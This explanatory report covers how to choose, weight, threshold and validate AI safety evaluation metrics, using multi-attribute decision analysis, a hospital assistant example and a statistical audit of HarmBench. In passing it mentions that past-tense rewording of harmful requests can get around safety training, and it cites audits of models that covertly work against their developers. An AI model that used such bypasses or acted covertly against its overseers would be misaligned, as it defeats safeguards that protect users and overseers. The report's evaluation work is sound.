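# Choosing and justifying AI safety evaluation metrics and their weights

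## Metrics, weights and decision rules: the basic ideas

An AI safety evaluation is a test, or more often a set of tests, of how an AI system behaves when it could do harm. For example, evaluators send a chatbot harmful requests and count how many it answers, or give an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by operating software) a job on a computer and record each time it exceeds its permissions. Most tests produce a number, but a system that scores as safer than another on one test often scores as less safe on a different one. Whoever judges the systems must therefore decide what to measure, how much each result counts and what level is good enough, and must be able to defend those choices to people who would have made different ones.

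The word "safety" does not determine which metrics, weights or decision rules to use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and concluded that safety is not a single concept. A benchmark is a standard set of test items with a fixed way of scoring them, and 79% of those reviewed rely on pass or fail rates as their main or only metric. Such a rate can count an insult and a usable recipe for poison as one failure each.

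The methods for making these choices openly come largely from multi-attribute decision analysis, the study of choices in which several objectives conflict. *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), a manual for officials from the UK Department for Communities and Local Government, identifies a 1976 book by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa as the field's first complete exposition. Keeney and Raiffa started from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann, Oskar Morgenstern and Leonard Savage developed in the 1940s and 1950s, and added procedures for comparing real options on many criteria at once.

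### Who decides, and for what

A developer has to decide whether to release a model, and often which of several candidate versions. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all run in-house tests before and after release, partly to correct weaknesses during training (Kumari, *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*).

An auditor checks a developer's safety from outside. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists different assignments for them. Apollo Research, for example, is to assess whether models could work covertly against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them, while Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. The company under audit helps decide what the auditor measures. OpenAI had already published four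 areas and seven principles that it wanted outside assessors to follow, including time to fix findings before publication, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors' access was very narrow; OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expected to deepen the arrangement.

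A regulator has a harder version of the same task because it writes rules for systems it has not seen. California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), though lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. California is also implementing SB 53, its 2025 transparency law for the most advanced models. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect the state's choices in implementing the law to affect AI governance well beyond California.

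Public raters publish results for anyone to use, so they cannot know what decisions readers will base on them. Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests AI systems for security and safety, launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks and named researchers, developers, policymakers and businesses as its intended users. HELM Safety, a leaderboard from Stanford University, gives each model a single average over five benchmarks.

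A buyer knows what it wants the system to do. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the users of evaluation reports. A hospital that wants an assistant to answer patients' questions and a bank that wants an agent to move money may read the same report and care about different results.

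Here, "overseer" means anyone who judges safety from outside the development team, whether a regulator, auditor, evaluation institute or public rater. The scores and weights that overseers, developers and buyers use all depend on a judgement about whose preferences count. The Department for Communities and Local Government does not say in general whose should, and asks only that the analyst address the question explicitly.

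### From a harm to a number

A construct is the property that a test is meant to measure. One example is a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, which Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, chose as a promising candidate for a property that could be measured on its own. (Their phrase "harmful refusal" means refusing harmful requests, which is the desired behaviour.) *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) points out that a benchmark, unlike a ruler, measures an abstract construct indirectly, and that no definite metric for that construct exists. Safety constructs pose a further difficulty because, according to *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), they are normative and context-dependent. People have to decide what counts as harmful, and the answer can change with the setting.

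A metric is a defined rule that turns observations of a system into a number or grade. One example is the share of requests that a model refuses on HarmBench, a benchmark of 400 items covering cybercrime, misinformation, chemical or biological harm and other misuse. The rule for this metric includes how the evaluator puts the request and who grades the reply. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*, the original evaluation wraps the requests in 16 methods of attack and uses one purpose-built classifier to judge the replies, whereas HELM Safety sends each request as it stands. HELM Safety also has two language models grade every reply on a five-point scale. When Stewart and colleagues reanalysed those grades, they counted a reply as a pass only if both judges gave it full marks, and the models on the leaderboard passed 67% of the items on average. A more lenient cut-off could only have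 raised that figure, with no change in any model's behaviour.

A proxy is a metric that stands in for a quantity one cannot observe directly. For example, an overseer who worries about people getting hurt usually relies on a refusal rate, which may not track how many people are hurt. Yu and colleagues give the case of a toxicity score that falls from 0.48 to 0.23. The score has roughly halved, but users' exposure to harm may not have, because nobody has established how the scale relates to events outside the test. Kumari reports that Anthropic raised a related worry in November 2026, that refusal rates on single prompts may not show how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

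Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is named for. As an example of poor construct validity, NIST notes that evaluators often claim a system is capable of mathematical reasoning when the benchmark they used measured something else. No weighting scheme can fix this, because a weight only changes how much a score counts.

### Three versions of one assistant

To illustrate the remaining terms, suppose a developer has tested three candidate versions of an assistant, A, B and C, for three kinds of failure. The first is harmful compliance, which means answering a request that the assistant should have refused. The second is wrongful refusal, which means refusing a request that it should have answered. The third is unauthorised actions, such as deleting a file without permission, counted per 1,000 agent tasks.

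These raw scores come in different units and cover different ranges, so 4% on one line and 4 on another have nothing in common. A value function deals with this by converting a raw score into how good that score is, usually from 0 for the worst level considered to 1 for the best. The simplest kind is a straight line:

v(x) = (worst level − x) / (worst level − best level)

The developer considers harmful compliance rates from 0 to 10%, so version A, at 2%, gets a value of (10 − 2) / 10 = 0.80. The table shows each raw score with its value in brackets.

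| Metric | Range considered, best to worst | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 0 to 10% | 2% (0.80) | 5% (0.50) | 3% (0.70) |
| Wrongful refusal | 0 to 20% | 14% (0.30) | 4% (0.80) | 8% (0.60) |
| Unauthorised actions per 1,000 agent tasks | 0 to 10 | 4 (0.60) | 3 (0.70) | 8 (0.20) |

The straight line is an assumption. The Department for Communities and Local Government regards it as good enough for many practical purposes, but gives exceptions, such as office space, where an extra square metre is worth a lot to people who are short of room and little to people who already have enough. Differences between values on the same metric can be compared, so a gain of 0.20 is worth half as much as a gain of 0.40. Ratios between values are not meaningful, because zero only marks the worst level that the developer chose to consider. A system that scores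 0.80 is therefore not "twice as safe" as one that scores 0.40.

It helps to check for dominance before debating which metrics matter most. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. Suppose a fourth version had 4% harmful compliance, 9% wrongful refusal and 8 unauthorised actions. Version C would dominate it, so the developer could drop the fourth version without deciding how bad any of the three failures is. As a precaution, the manual suggests asking whether the dominated option has an advantage that the chosen metrics leave out.

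Among A, B and C the check removes nothing. A has less harmful compliance than B, but B does better on the other two metrics. A also beats C on harmful compliance and on unauthorised actions, and loses to it on wrongful refusal. Between B and C, B leads on wrongful refusal and unauthorised actions while C leads on harmful compliance. Every choice among the three therefore gives up something on one metric to get something on another, and the test results cannot show whether the exchange is worth making. (The comparison also assumes accurate scores. If C's lead of two percentage points over B on harmful compliance were an accident of sampling, B would dominate C.)

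### Adding up, setting limits, or leaving the scores apart

One way to make the exchange explicit is to assign weights. A weight is the value of moving one metric from its worst to its best considered level, relative to the same move on the others. If harmful compliance has a weight of 0.50 and wrongful refusal 0.25, then cutting harmful compliance from 10% to zero is worth twice as much as cutting wrongful refusal from 20% to zero. The weights depend on these ranges. If the developer had considered harmful compliance only between 0 and 5%, the full move would be a smaller improvement and would deserve a smaller weight. Weights have to come from people's judgements, through procedures known as weight elicitation. Practice in AI measurement is still young. When NIST (2025) described its own scoring method, it listed the weighting of indicators as something it intended to explore.

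With values and weights in hand, the usual way to combine them is the additive formula:

V(x) = Σ wᵢ · vᵢ(xᵢ), with Σ wᵢ = 1

Here xᵢ is the option's raw score on metric i, vᵢ is the value function for that metric and wᵢ its weight. The result V(x) is a composite score, one number made from several metrics, and it lies between 0 and 1 because the weights sum to 1. For the three versions, with w₁ for harmful compliance, w₂ for wrongful refusal and w₃ for unauthorised actions, it gives:

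V(A) = 0.80w₁ + 0.30w₂ + 0.60w₃

V(B) = 0.50w₁ + 0.80w₂ + 0.70w₃

V(C) = 0.70w₁ + 0.60w₂ + 0.20w₃

A scores higher than B exactly when 0.30w₁ is greater than 0.50w₂ + 0.10w₃, so the choice between them depends on how much weight harmful compliance gets relative to the other two failures. Each version can rank first under some weights. Weights of 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10 put A first with 0.73, equal weights put B first with 0.67, and weights of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05 put C first with 0.64, against 0.615 for both A and B.

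The additive formula is a compensatory rule, meaning that a gain on one metric can make up for a loss on another. It is legitimate only under preferential independence, the condition that trade-offs among some objectives do not depend on the levels of the others. It also ranks only the options on the list. The Department for Communities and Local Government warns that the best option in such an analysis may still do more harm than good, in which case doing nothing would be preferable. A developer can likewise choose to release none of the three, but the formula ranks that option only if someone has put it on the list.

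A threshold addresses part of that problem by setting a level on one metric that an option must meet, whatever the other metrics show. If the developer allows at most 5 unauthorised actions per 1,000 tasks, version C fails with 8, despite its modest rate of harmful compliance. AI companies' safety frameworks rely on rules of this kind. However, a pass-or-fail rule discards information. A and B both pass, and the rule doesn't show which is better. A version with 5.1 unauthorised actions would fail even if it were perfect on everything else, while one with 4.9 would pass. Choosing the number 5 is also as much a value judgement as choosing a weight.

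The remaining option is to publish a profile, which lists the scores side by side without combining them. The table above is a profile, which decision analysts call a performance matrix. Consumer magazines present toasters this way, and according to the manual, the format suits them well because their thousands of readers have different priorities. The same reasoning applies to a public rater of AI systems. A profile also shows differences that a composite can hide. Stewart and colleagues note that two models with the same total can differ sharply on a specific behaviour.

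However, readers of a profile tend to combine the scores themselves, often badly. They add them up, which treats every metric as equally important, or they reject any option that looks weak on one metric, using a cut-off they have never examined. The manual therefore advises against putting 0-to-100 scores in a table if nobody intends to add them up, because the common scale gives the false impression that adding them makes sense. Using a profile also still requires a judgement about how much each metric matters relative to the others. A release committee that picks B over A has decided that fewer wrongful refusals and slightly fewer unauthorised actions outweigh three more percentage points of harmful compliance, even if nobody wrote down a weight.

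## Deciding what the evaluation must settle and which harms to measure

The comparison of versions A, B and C began with three metrics already in place, but somebody has to choose them. The easiest way is to look up which benchmarks exist and run those. Ralph Keeney's *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, objects to a similar habit among decision makers, who tend to start from the options in front of them. Keeney calls this backward because options matter only as means to what people value, though he accepts some going back and forth between values and options. Similarly, a benchmark is useful to an overseer only if its result bears on a consequence the overseer cares about, so the overseer has to identify those consequences before choosing benchmarks.

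### Writing down the decision

Keeney's *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992) starts from a "decision frame" with two parts. The decision context is the set of options open to the decision maker. The fundamental objectives are the consequences important enough to drive the choice. For an AI system, the frame should also include the deployment setting, because a reply that is harmless to one user can be dangerous to another.

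Suppose a hospital is considering the assistant from the earlier example for answering patients' messages. Its safety committee might write:

- **Decision:** who or what answers patients' messages during a six-month trial.
- **Options:** version A, B or C alone; version B with a nurse approving every reply about medicines; or the present service, in which nurses answer by telephone during the day.
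- **Setting:** adult outpatients who write in English or Spanish, often over several messages and often at night. The assistant can read records and move appointments, but cannot prescribe.

Each line affects what is worth measuring. Patients write several messages in a row, so a test of single questions would miss part of what the assistant does. The assistant can move appointments, so unauthorised actions matter. Patients who need help at night currently get no answer, a harm that is easy to overlook if the comparison covers only A, B and C and leaves out the telephone service.

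Yu and colleagues worked in this order when they built a trial benchmark for chatbots that answer American teenagers about mental health. They limited it to one population because risks vary with age and region. In their prompts, a teenager discloses a problem directly, hints at it, hides it in role-play or reveals it gradually over a conversation. They then graded the replies on five dimensions of competence, including responsiveness and building an alliance with the teenager. If they had started from existing benchmarks of harmful requests, they would probably have counted refusals instead, although a flat refusal can be a very bad answer to a suicidal teenager.

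### Separating ends from means

The next step is to list what people want from the decision and arrange the list as an objectives hierarchy, a tree with broad objectives at the top and their parts below. Keeney advises asking each person separately, so that the first speaker's ideas don't steer the others. The analyst then asks why each item is important. An item is a means if it is important because it serves another objective, and a candidate for an end if people care about it for its own sake.

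Keeney's example is the US Environmental Protection Agency's work on carbon monoxide. The agency could aim to reduce emissions, the concentration of the gas in the air, people's exposure to it, or the resulting damage to health. Each aim is a means to the next. Aims closer to health give the agency more options, because it can protect health in ways other than cutting emissions.

A refusal rate is near the start of a similar chain. The hospital wants the assistant to refuse dangerous requests so that fewer patients get dangerous instructions and, as a result, fewer are injured. The assistant could also prevent injuries by stating the safe dose, asking a follow-up question or passing the conversation to a nurse. Sometimes refusing causes injury. A patient who has swallowed too many painkillers and asks how many are dangerous needs an answer at once, but a committee that treated the refusal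 rate as an end in itself would count a refusal here as a success.

It is also possible to go too far up the chain. Keeney wants a fundamental objective to be essential, meaning that the options under consideration affect it, and controllable, meaning that the decision maker's tools for affecting it all lie within the decision. "Improve patients' quality of life" fails the second condition, because most of what the hospital can do for quality of life has nothing to do with messages. The committee might settle on this hierarchy:

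- Fewer patients come to harm
  - from dangerous advice
  - from delayed treatment
  - from self-harm after a conversation
- Patients keep control of their records and appointments
  - fewer disclosures to the wrong person
  - fewer changes that nobody asked for
- Patients get useful answers to ordinary questions
- Nurses spend less time on routine messages

Each lower item in the hierarchy is part of the item above it, not a cause of it. Causes, such as refusals and handovers to a nurse, go in a separate diagram of means. Comparing the hierarchy with the three original metrics also shows what the metrics miss. Harmful compliance is a proxy for dangerous advice, unauthorised actions cover changes that nobody asked for, and wrongful refusal relates to useful answers and partly to delayed treatment. None of the three relates to disclosures or nurses' time, and they relate to self-harm only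 indirectly, if at all.

### Complete, but short enough to use

Decision analysts broadly agree on what makes a good set of objectives. *Methods to inform the development of concise objectives hierarchies*, by Marttunen, Haag and colleagues, collects the criteria from the field's textbooks. The set should be complete, concise, free of double counting, understandable and measurable. If the analyst plans to add up scores, the objectives should also be preferentially independent, which needs to be checked separately.

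It is hard to write a complete list of objectives. In *Generating Objectives* (2008) and follow-up work, Bond, Carlson and Keeney asked people to list their objectives for a personal decision and then showed them a master list. In one experiment, MBA students choosing a summer internship listed an average of 6.4 objectives, then marked an average of 19.6 of the 34 on the master list as relevant to them. The objectives they had missed were about as important to them as the ones they had listed. Telling students that their lists were probably incomplete and asking for at least nine more objectives helped. Among those who added any, the average list grew to about 12.

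A safety committee has no complete list of possible harms, but it can identify some from records of past incidents. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 the year before, and cautions that the database favours English-language media and prominent cases. It also describes an analysis of more than 35,000 conversation excerpts from users of Replika, a companion app, which found harms arising from the relationship between user and chatbot. Most AI safety frameworks leave these harms out. The hospital might add an objective about patients who come to rely on the assistant instead of their doctor.

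Keeping both a means and its end on the list leads to double counting. If the committee kept both "fewer dangerous answers" and "fewer injuries from dangerous advice", a version that did well on one would usually get credit twice for the same improvement.

Lists of objectives for public decisions often grow too long, the opposite of the MBA students' problem. Marttunen and colleagues, who work mostly on environmental cases, say this happens because specialists want all their usual indicators included, stakeholders add objectives that favour the option they already prefer, and analysts hesitate to leave out anyone's concern. But merging objectives to shorten the list can make them too broad to measure, and people tend to give a merged objective less weight than they would have given its parts. There is no accepted number of objectives to aim for. The same researchers suggest an early questionnaire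 on relevance and, once scores exist, a check for metrics that rise and fall together. With only three versions of an assistant, that second check would be weak, since two unrelated metrics can easily rise and fall together across three cases.

### From one objective to candidate metrics

Keeney uses the term "attribute" for what this report calls a metric, a measure of how well an option achieves an objective. He distinguishes natural, constructed and proxy attributes. The table applies these categories to the branch on delayed treatment.

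| Kind of attribute | What it is | Candidate metric for delayed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | A count or unit already in common use | Patients per 10,000 conversations who got urgent treatment late because of a reply |
| Constructed | A scale that people write for the decision | Nurses' grade for each test conversation, from 0 (immediate, correct referral) to 4 (a patient in danger told to wait) |
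| Proxy | An indirect measure of the objective | Share of urgent test conversations in which the assistant recommends emergency care by its second reply |

The natural attribute is closest to what the committee cares about, but the hospital can only collect it after exposing patients to the risk. The constructed scale can be used before the trial, but it takes nurses' time. It is also partly a proxy, because the grades describe what the assistant wrote rather than what happened to patients. The proxy in the last row is easy to collect, but an assistant that sent every patient to the emergency department would get a perfect score on it. The committee would therefore need a second metric, such as the share of non-urgent conversations in which the assistant recommends the emergency department.

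In *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, Keeney and Gregory (2005) say an attribute should be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. The proxy is operational, since the hospital can collect the data, and understandable, since the committee can see what 93% means. It is unambiguous only if two graders would agree on what counts as recommending emergency care. It is not comprehensive, because it scores a ten-minute delay the same as a two-day delay, and it is not direct, because it doesn't measure any patient's health.

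A natural attribute can contain a value judgement even when it looks neutral. If the objective is to minimise loss of life, counting deaths treats the death of a ten-year-old and that of an eighty-year-old as equally bad. Counting expected years lost gives 66 for the child and 6 for the older person in Keeney's example, so preventing the child's death becomes eleven times as important. The committee makes that judgement when it chooses the unit, before it discusses weights.

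### What developers and evaluators measure in practice

Most safety benchmarks do not appear to come from a process like this. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 38% ground their definitions or proxies in an established framework, an outside regulation or a social standard, and only 34% state which risks they leave out. Sixty-eight percent rely on isolated single turns, meaning one message and one reply, which matters a good deal to the hospital.

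The review also sorts the benchmarks on a grid borrowed from risk management, according to whether safety testers know of a risk (awareness) and whether anyone has evidence of how the failure happens (understanding).

| | Evidence exists | Evidence is lacking |
|---|---|---|
| **Testers have the risk in view** | Known knowns: 170 benchmarks, e.g. toxic language drawn out by established prompts | Known unknowns: 33, e.g. searches for new ways around a model's safeguards |
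| **Testers do not have it in view** | Unknown knowns: 5, e.g. worse performance on inputs unlike the training data, a problem familiar from other research | Unknown unknowns: 2, e.g. unplanned herding among several interacting agents |

The 170 known knowns are 81% of the total. Yu and colleagues treat the imbalance as a blind spot, since a developer can prepare a system for every risk in the first cell and leave it vulnerable to the rest. They classified the benchmarks by hand and call the counts indicative. Some of the imbalance comes from the format, because people need an idea of what they are looking for to write a fixed test. The last cell will therefore always be nearly empty unless researchers use open-ended methods, such as letting many agents interact and studying what they do. The grid also counts benchmarks rather than hours of testing, so it leaves out the exploratory work that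 companies do in private.

Interviews suggest that such private work matters more to companies than published benchmarks do. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University interviewed five people who had developed safety benchmarks, between November 2025 and January 2026. Four worked in industry at the time and one in academia, and their benchmarks covered topics including mental health, bias and human well-being. Those in industry said that their own safety evaluations relied on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), user logs and user feedback rather than published benchmarks. One interviewee had put a benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and never found out whether other developers used it. Four had no plans to update their benchmarks. The fifth updated his regularly and gave each data set an estimated expiry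 date, because he expected new models to learn the published prompts during training.

The developers also disagreed about how to handle raters' disagreements about harm. The participant who worked on mental health held training sessions and several rounds of annotation to bring his experts closer to agreement. Another participant thought a benchmark should preserve the disagreement, since people in different parts of the world recognise different stereotypes. A committee that adopts either person's benchmark also accepts that person's view of whose idea of harm counts.

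Five interviews cannot show how common any of this is, and the researchers recruited mainly through their own professional networks and social media. But the results developers publish are consistent with the interviews. Stanford HAI checked which results the developers of seven prominent models from 2025 had reported. They had reported 36 of 63 possible results on nine benchmarks of general capability, but only 5 of 63 on nine benchmarks of safety and responsible AI. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the latter nine, and only GPT-5.2 had one on StrongREJECT, which tests how well a model resists attempts to get around its refusals.

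A developer with an empty entry may still have tested its model. Stanford HAI notes that the companies run internal evaluations but rarely report results on a common set of benchmarks, and this count leaves out results on any safety benchmark outside these nine. An overseer who wants to compare the seven models on harm therefore has almost no comparable published results, and is likely to fall back on whatever a public leaderboard includes.

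### When the only affordable tests are the existing ones

A practical objection is that few overseers have the resources to do all this. One benchmark developer needed repeated meetings, which he found extremely hard to organise, to get experts to agree on labels for mental-health conversations, and that was for one kind of harm. A hospital with eight objectives will use existing benchmarks rather than build eight of its own.

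That is a good reason not to demand a new test for every objective, but a weaker reason to skip identifying the objectives. *Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models* describes a decision maker who receives a ready-made list of attributes before she has had a chance to think about what she wants. She then identifies her objectives and builds models that predict from the attributes how well each option would meet them. The hospital could do a rough version of this by asking its nurses what a harmful compliance rate of 2% or 5% would mean for injuries among its own patients. Their answers would be guesses, but other people could examine and dispute them.

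*Between Rigor and Reality* raises a different worry, that evaluations designed from the top down are slow to absorb what people learn once a system is in use. It favours "bricolage", building an evaluation from the materials at hand. The evaluation may begin with a theory of the harm, and evaluators revise it as evidence arrives from deployment. The objection is sound when nobody revises the hierarchy, but it isn't a reason to avoid writing one, since the committee can add a branch when it finds a harm in the user logs that it had missed.

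Writing down an objective also costs far less than measuring it. The committee can use existing tests where they fit and list the unmeasured objectives beside the measured ones:

| Objective | Evidence before the trial |
|---|---|
| Less harm from dangerous advice | Harmful compliance rate, single requests only |
| Less harm from delayed treatment | Nurses' grades on a small set of test conversations |
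| Less self-harm after a conversation | None |
| Fewer disclosures to the wrong person | None |
| Fewer changes that nobody asked for | Unauthorised actions per 1,000 agent tasks |
| Useful answers to ordinary questions | Wrongful refusal rate |
| Less nurses' time on routine messages | None; the hospital will record it during the trial |
| Less reliance on the assistant in place of a doctor | None |

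The committee can act on a row marked "none", for example by sending any message that mentions self-harm straight to a nurse, or by withholding access to records until somebody has tested for disclosures. If the committee left those rows out, readers could easily mistake the missing evidence for a clean result, and a developer who tuned the assistant to do well on the measured harms might make the unmeasured ones worse without anyone noticing. The list doesn't show how large an unmeasured harm is, and it can't include a harm that nobody on the committee thought of.

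Yu and colleagues ask benchmark authors for the same kind of statement. Their example is a benchmark of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) whose authors disclose that they did not test manipulation over several turns. The hospital would know from that disclosure that a good score does not cover most of its night-time conversations.

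## Checking that a metric measures the harm it is named for

A hospital that uses the harmful compliance rate as its evidence of dangerous advice assumes that the two rise and fall together. Psychologists face the same problem with tests of intelligence or personality, and AI researchers have borrowed their methods for checking what a test measures. An evaluator can run these checks roughly in order of effort, starting with the easiest. Reading the test items takes a few hours, while comparing scores with what happened after release requires records of real use that few outsiders can get.

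### Reading the items

Content coverage is how well the items represent the situations in which the harm could occur. The evaluator checks this by listing those situations and counting the items for each. HarmBench has 56 items on chemical or biological harm and 100 on copyright, but no category for medical advice, so the hospital learns little from it about how a model would answer a patient who asks whether to double a dose.

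The wording of test prompts matters as well as their subject. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), putting a harmful request in the past tense can get around a model's safety training, so a benchmark that has only present-tense requests fails to test an easy way around that training. Labels can also hide gaps in what a benchmark covers. Yu and colleagues describe work in which prompts labelled "violent wrongdoing" fell into distinct groups, including operational planning and role-played stories.

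In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts coded 445 articles from six leading conferences that each introduced a benchmark for language models. Of these articles, 78.2% defined what they measured, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested, and alignment benchmarks often had contested targets such as harmlessness. At least 27.0% of the benchmarks included items chosen because the data were easy to obtain. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to. These percentages are approximate, since agreement was only moderate when two experts coded the same article (a kappa of 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Most of the benchmarks test capabilities rather than safety.

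### Whether the metric still separates the systems

A benchmark is saturated when the systems being compared score so close together, usually near the top, that their differences are hard to tell from noise. In their audit of HELM Safety, Stewart and colleagues selected the four of its five datasets that could plausibly measure refusal of harmful requests. On three of them (SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and the harmful part of XSTest), the mean pass rates are between 0.92 and 0.94, and almost every model passes almost every item. Only HarmBench, with a mean pass rate of 0.67, still separates the models well. When two models' averages over the four datasets differ, HarmBench probably accounts for most of the difference.

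Whether a benchmark is saturated depends on which systems are tested. The same three datasets might separate weaker models well, and they can still identify a model that answers blatantly harmful requests, but they are of little use for choosing between two good models. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found 29 highly or very highly saturated. Older benchmarks were saturated somewhat more often than newer ones, but the difference was not statistically significant, so an evaluator has to judge saturation from recent scores, not from a benchmark's age.

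The bottom of the scale needs checking too, by working out what a system with no skill at all would score. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, did this for R-Judge, which asks a model to decide whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. Its headline metric is F1, which combines the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right (precision) with the share of unsafe records that the model catches (recall). Since 52.7% of the 571 records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1:

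F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690

That beats five of the 21 models tested, all of which distinguish safe from unsafe records to some degree. Balanced accuracy, which averages performance on safe and unsafe records, gives the same program 0.5, the score of a coin toss. Wang and colleagues point out that the flaw in F1 was already known, but R-Judge still uses F1 for its headline score.

### Whether a repeat test gives the same answer

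A metric is reliable if repeating the test would give about the same score. Part of the variation comes from chance in which items the test happens to include. Suppose the developer measured harmful compliance of 5% for version B and 3% for version C on 400 requests each. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 400 + 0.03 × 0.97 / 400) ≈ 0.014

or 1.4 percentage points. A 95% interval for C's lead therefore runs from about −0.7 to 4.7 points, and the two versions may be equally safe. If the rates stayed the same, the developer would need about 740 requests for each version before the interval excluded zero, or perhaps fewer if both versions got the same requests and the developer compared them item by item. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

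Running the same prompts again does not show whether the score would change if the prompts were worded differently. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an experiment in which small changes in prompt format changed LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. That model is old and the tasks tested capability, so the survey treats a similar effect on safety scores as something to test for rather than an established fact. An evaluator can do this by writing several versions of each prompt and checking whether the ranking of the systems changes.

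The grader can also be unreliable. Many evaluators use a language model as the judge, which can favour long answers, tidy formatting or a style like its own. This matters for safety tests because refusals often look different from helpful answers. Agreement between two AI judges is weak evidence that their grades are right, since both may have the same bias. The evaluator therefore needs to compare some of the grades with those of human experts. In Yu and colleagues' benchmark for teenagers' mental health, the AI judge matched an expert exactly on 77% of 30 sampled items. They disagreed mainly where the expert saw a meaning beyond the explicit wording. The hospital's patients may also hint at distress without stating it.

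### One attribute or several

Two models can each pass 67% of HarmBench's items and fail different ones. One score can still describe each model well if the items differ only in difficulty, but if they measure different things, the score mixes those things together.

Item response theory, a family of statistical methods from educational testing, helps to tell these cases apart. It gives each AI model an ability, which here means a tendency to refuse harmful requests. It gives each item a difficulty and a discrimination, meaning how sharply the item separates models with more ability from models with less. The chance of a pass rises as a model's ability exceeds the item's difficulty:

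P(model i passes item j) = σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ))

Here θᵢ is the model's ability, bⱼ the item's difficulty, aⱼ its discrimination, and σ an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. A multidimensional version gives each model several abilities instead of one. If a single tendency to refuse explains the scores, the extra abilities should not improve predictions much.

Stewart and colleagues tried this on the results of 81 AI models on 398 HarmBench items. They hid a fifth of the responses, fitted each statistical model to the rest and tested how well it predicted the hidden ones, repeating this for five random splits. They scored the predictions by log-loss, which is lower for better predictions and penalises confident mistakes heavily. Predicting a 67% chance of a pass every time would give a log-loss of about 0.63.

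| Statistical model | Log-loss on hidden responses |
|---|---|
| One ability, basic version | 0.470 |
| One ability, best version (each item also has a minimum chance of a pass) | 0.322 |
| Two to ten abilities, with no labels for the items | 0.282 to 0.287 |
| Three named factors: standard, contextual and copyright items | 0.258 |
| Seven named factors: HarmBench's own harm categories | 0.255 |

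The drop from 0.470 to 0.258 overstates the case against a single score. A simpler one-ability model, in which every item has the same discrimination, got 0.330, so the basic version seems to have fitted badly partly for reasons other than having only one ability. The fairer comparison is between the best one-ability model, at 0.322, and the three-factor model, at 0.258. The one-ability model gave the actual outcomes a typical probability (a geometric mean) of about 72%, against 77% for the three-factor model. The gain is modest, but it appeared in all five splits.

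The three factors group items by type of request. The 199 standard items are direct harmful requests, the 99 contextual items place a harmful request in a longer scenario, and the 100 copyright items are requests for protected text. Abilities on the standard and contextual items correlate at 0.785, while the copyright factor correlates with the other two at only 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues suggest this is probably because reproducing a song or a book depends mostly on what a model memorised in training, whereas refusing a request for a weapon depends on how it responds to danger.

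To test whether copyright explained the whole result, the researchers removed the copyright items and compared a one-factor model with a two-factor model. The two-factor model still predicted better in every split, but by much less (0.278 against 0.293). The evidence that HarmBench mixes copyright with something else is therefore stronger than the evidence that direct and contextual requests measure different tendencies, and the researchers do not treat the smaller gap as proof of two constructs.

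Stewart and colleagues also looked for items on which models from different developers behave differently despite having the same overall ability. In educational testing, examiners do this to find questions that favour one group of pupils over equally able pupils from another. They sorted 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models into three bands by estimated ability, then compared pass rates on each item within the bands. They set the cut-off for flagging an item by simulating 5,000 sets of results with no differences between developers. When they matched the models on overall ability, they flagged 13 items. When they matched them separately on standard, contextual and copyright ability, only one flag remained. With a second statistical method, the number of flags fell from 17 to two.

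Most of the apparent differences between developers seem to have come from mixing unlike items in one score. However, the groups are small, and models from the same company share training methods, so they are not independent cases. The narrower ability estimates also come from the items being tested and can absorb a real difference between the companies. Stewart and colleagues therefore do not claim that OpenAI and Anthropic models behave alike, or that either company's models are safer.

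For these 81 models, the audit rules out reading the HarmBench score as a measure of one tendency to refuse. It does not establish how many constructs HarmBench measures, or that a tendency to refuse causes the scores. The results apply only to these models and to HELM Safety's grading by two AI judges, and the analysis has not been repeated with HarmBench's original classifier.

### Comparing a metric with related and unrelated ones

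If two metrics measure the same construct, they should rank systems similarly. Psychologists call this agreement convergent evidence. Discriminant evidence shows that a metric does not agree too closely with metrics of something else. For instance, a new refusal test should agree more with other refusal tests than with a mathematics exam.

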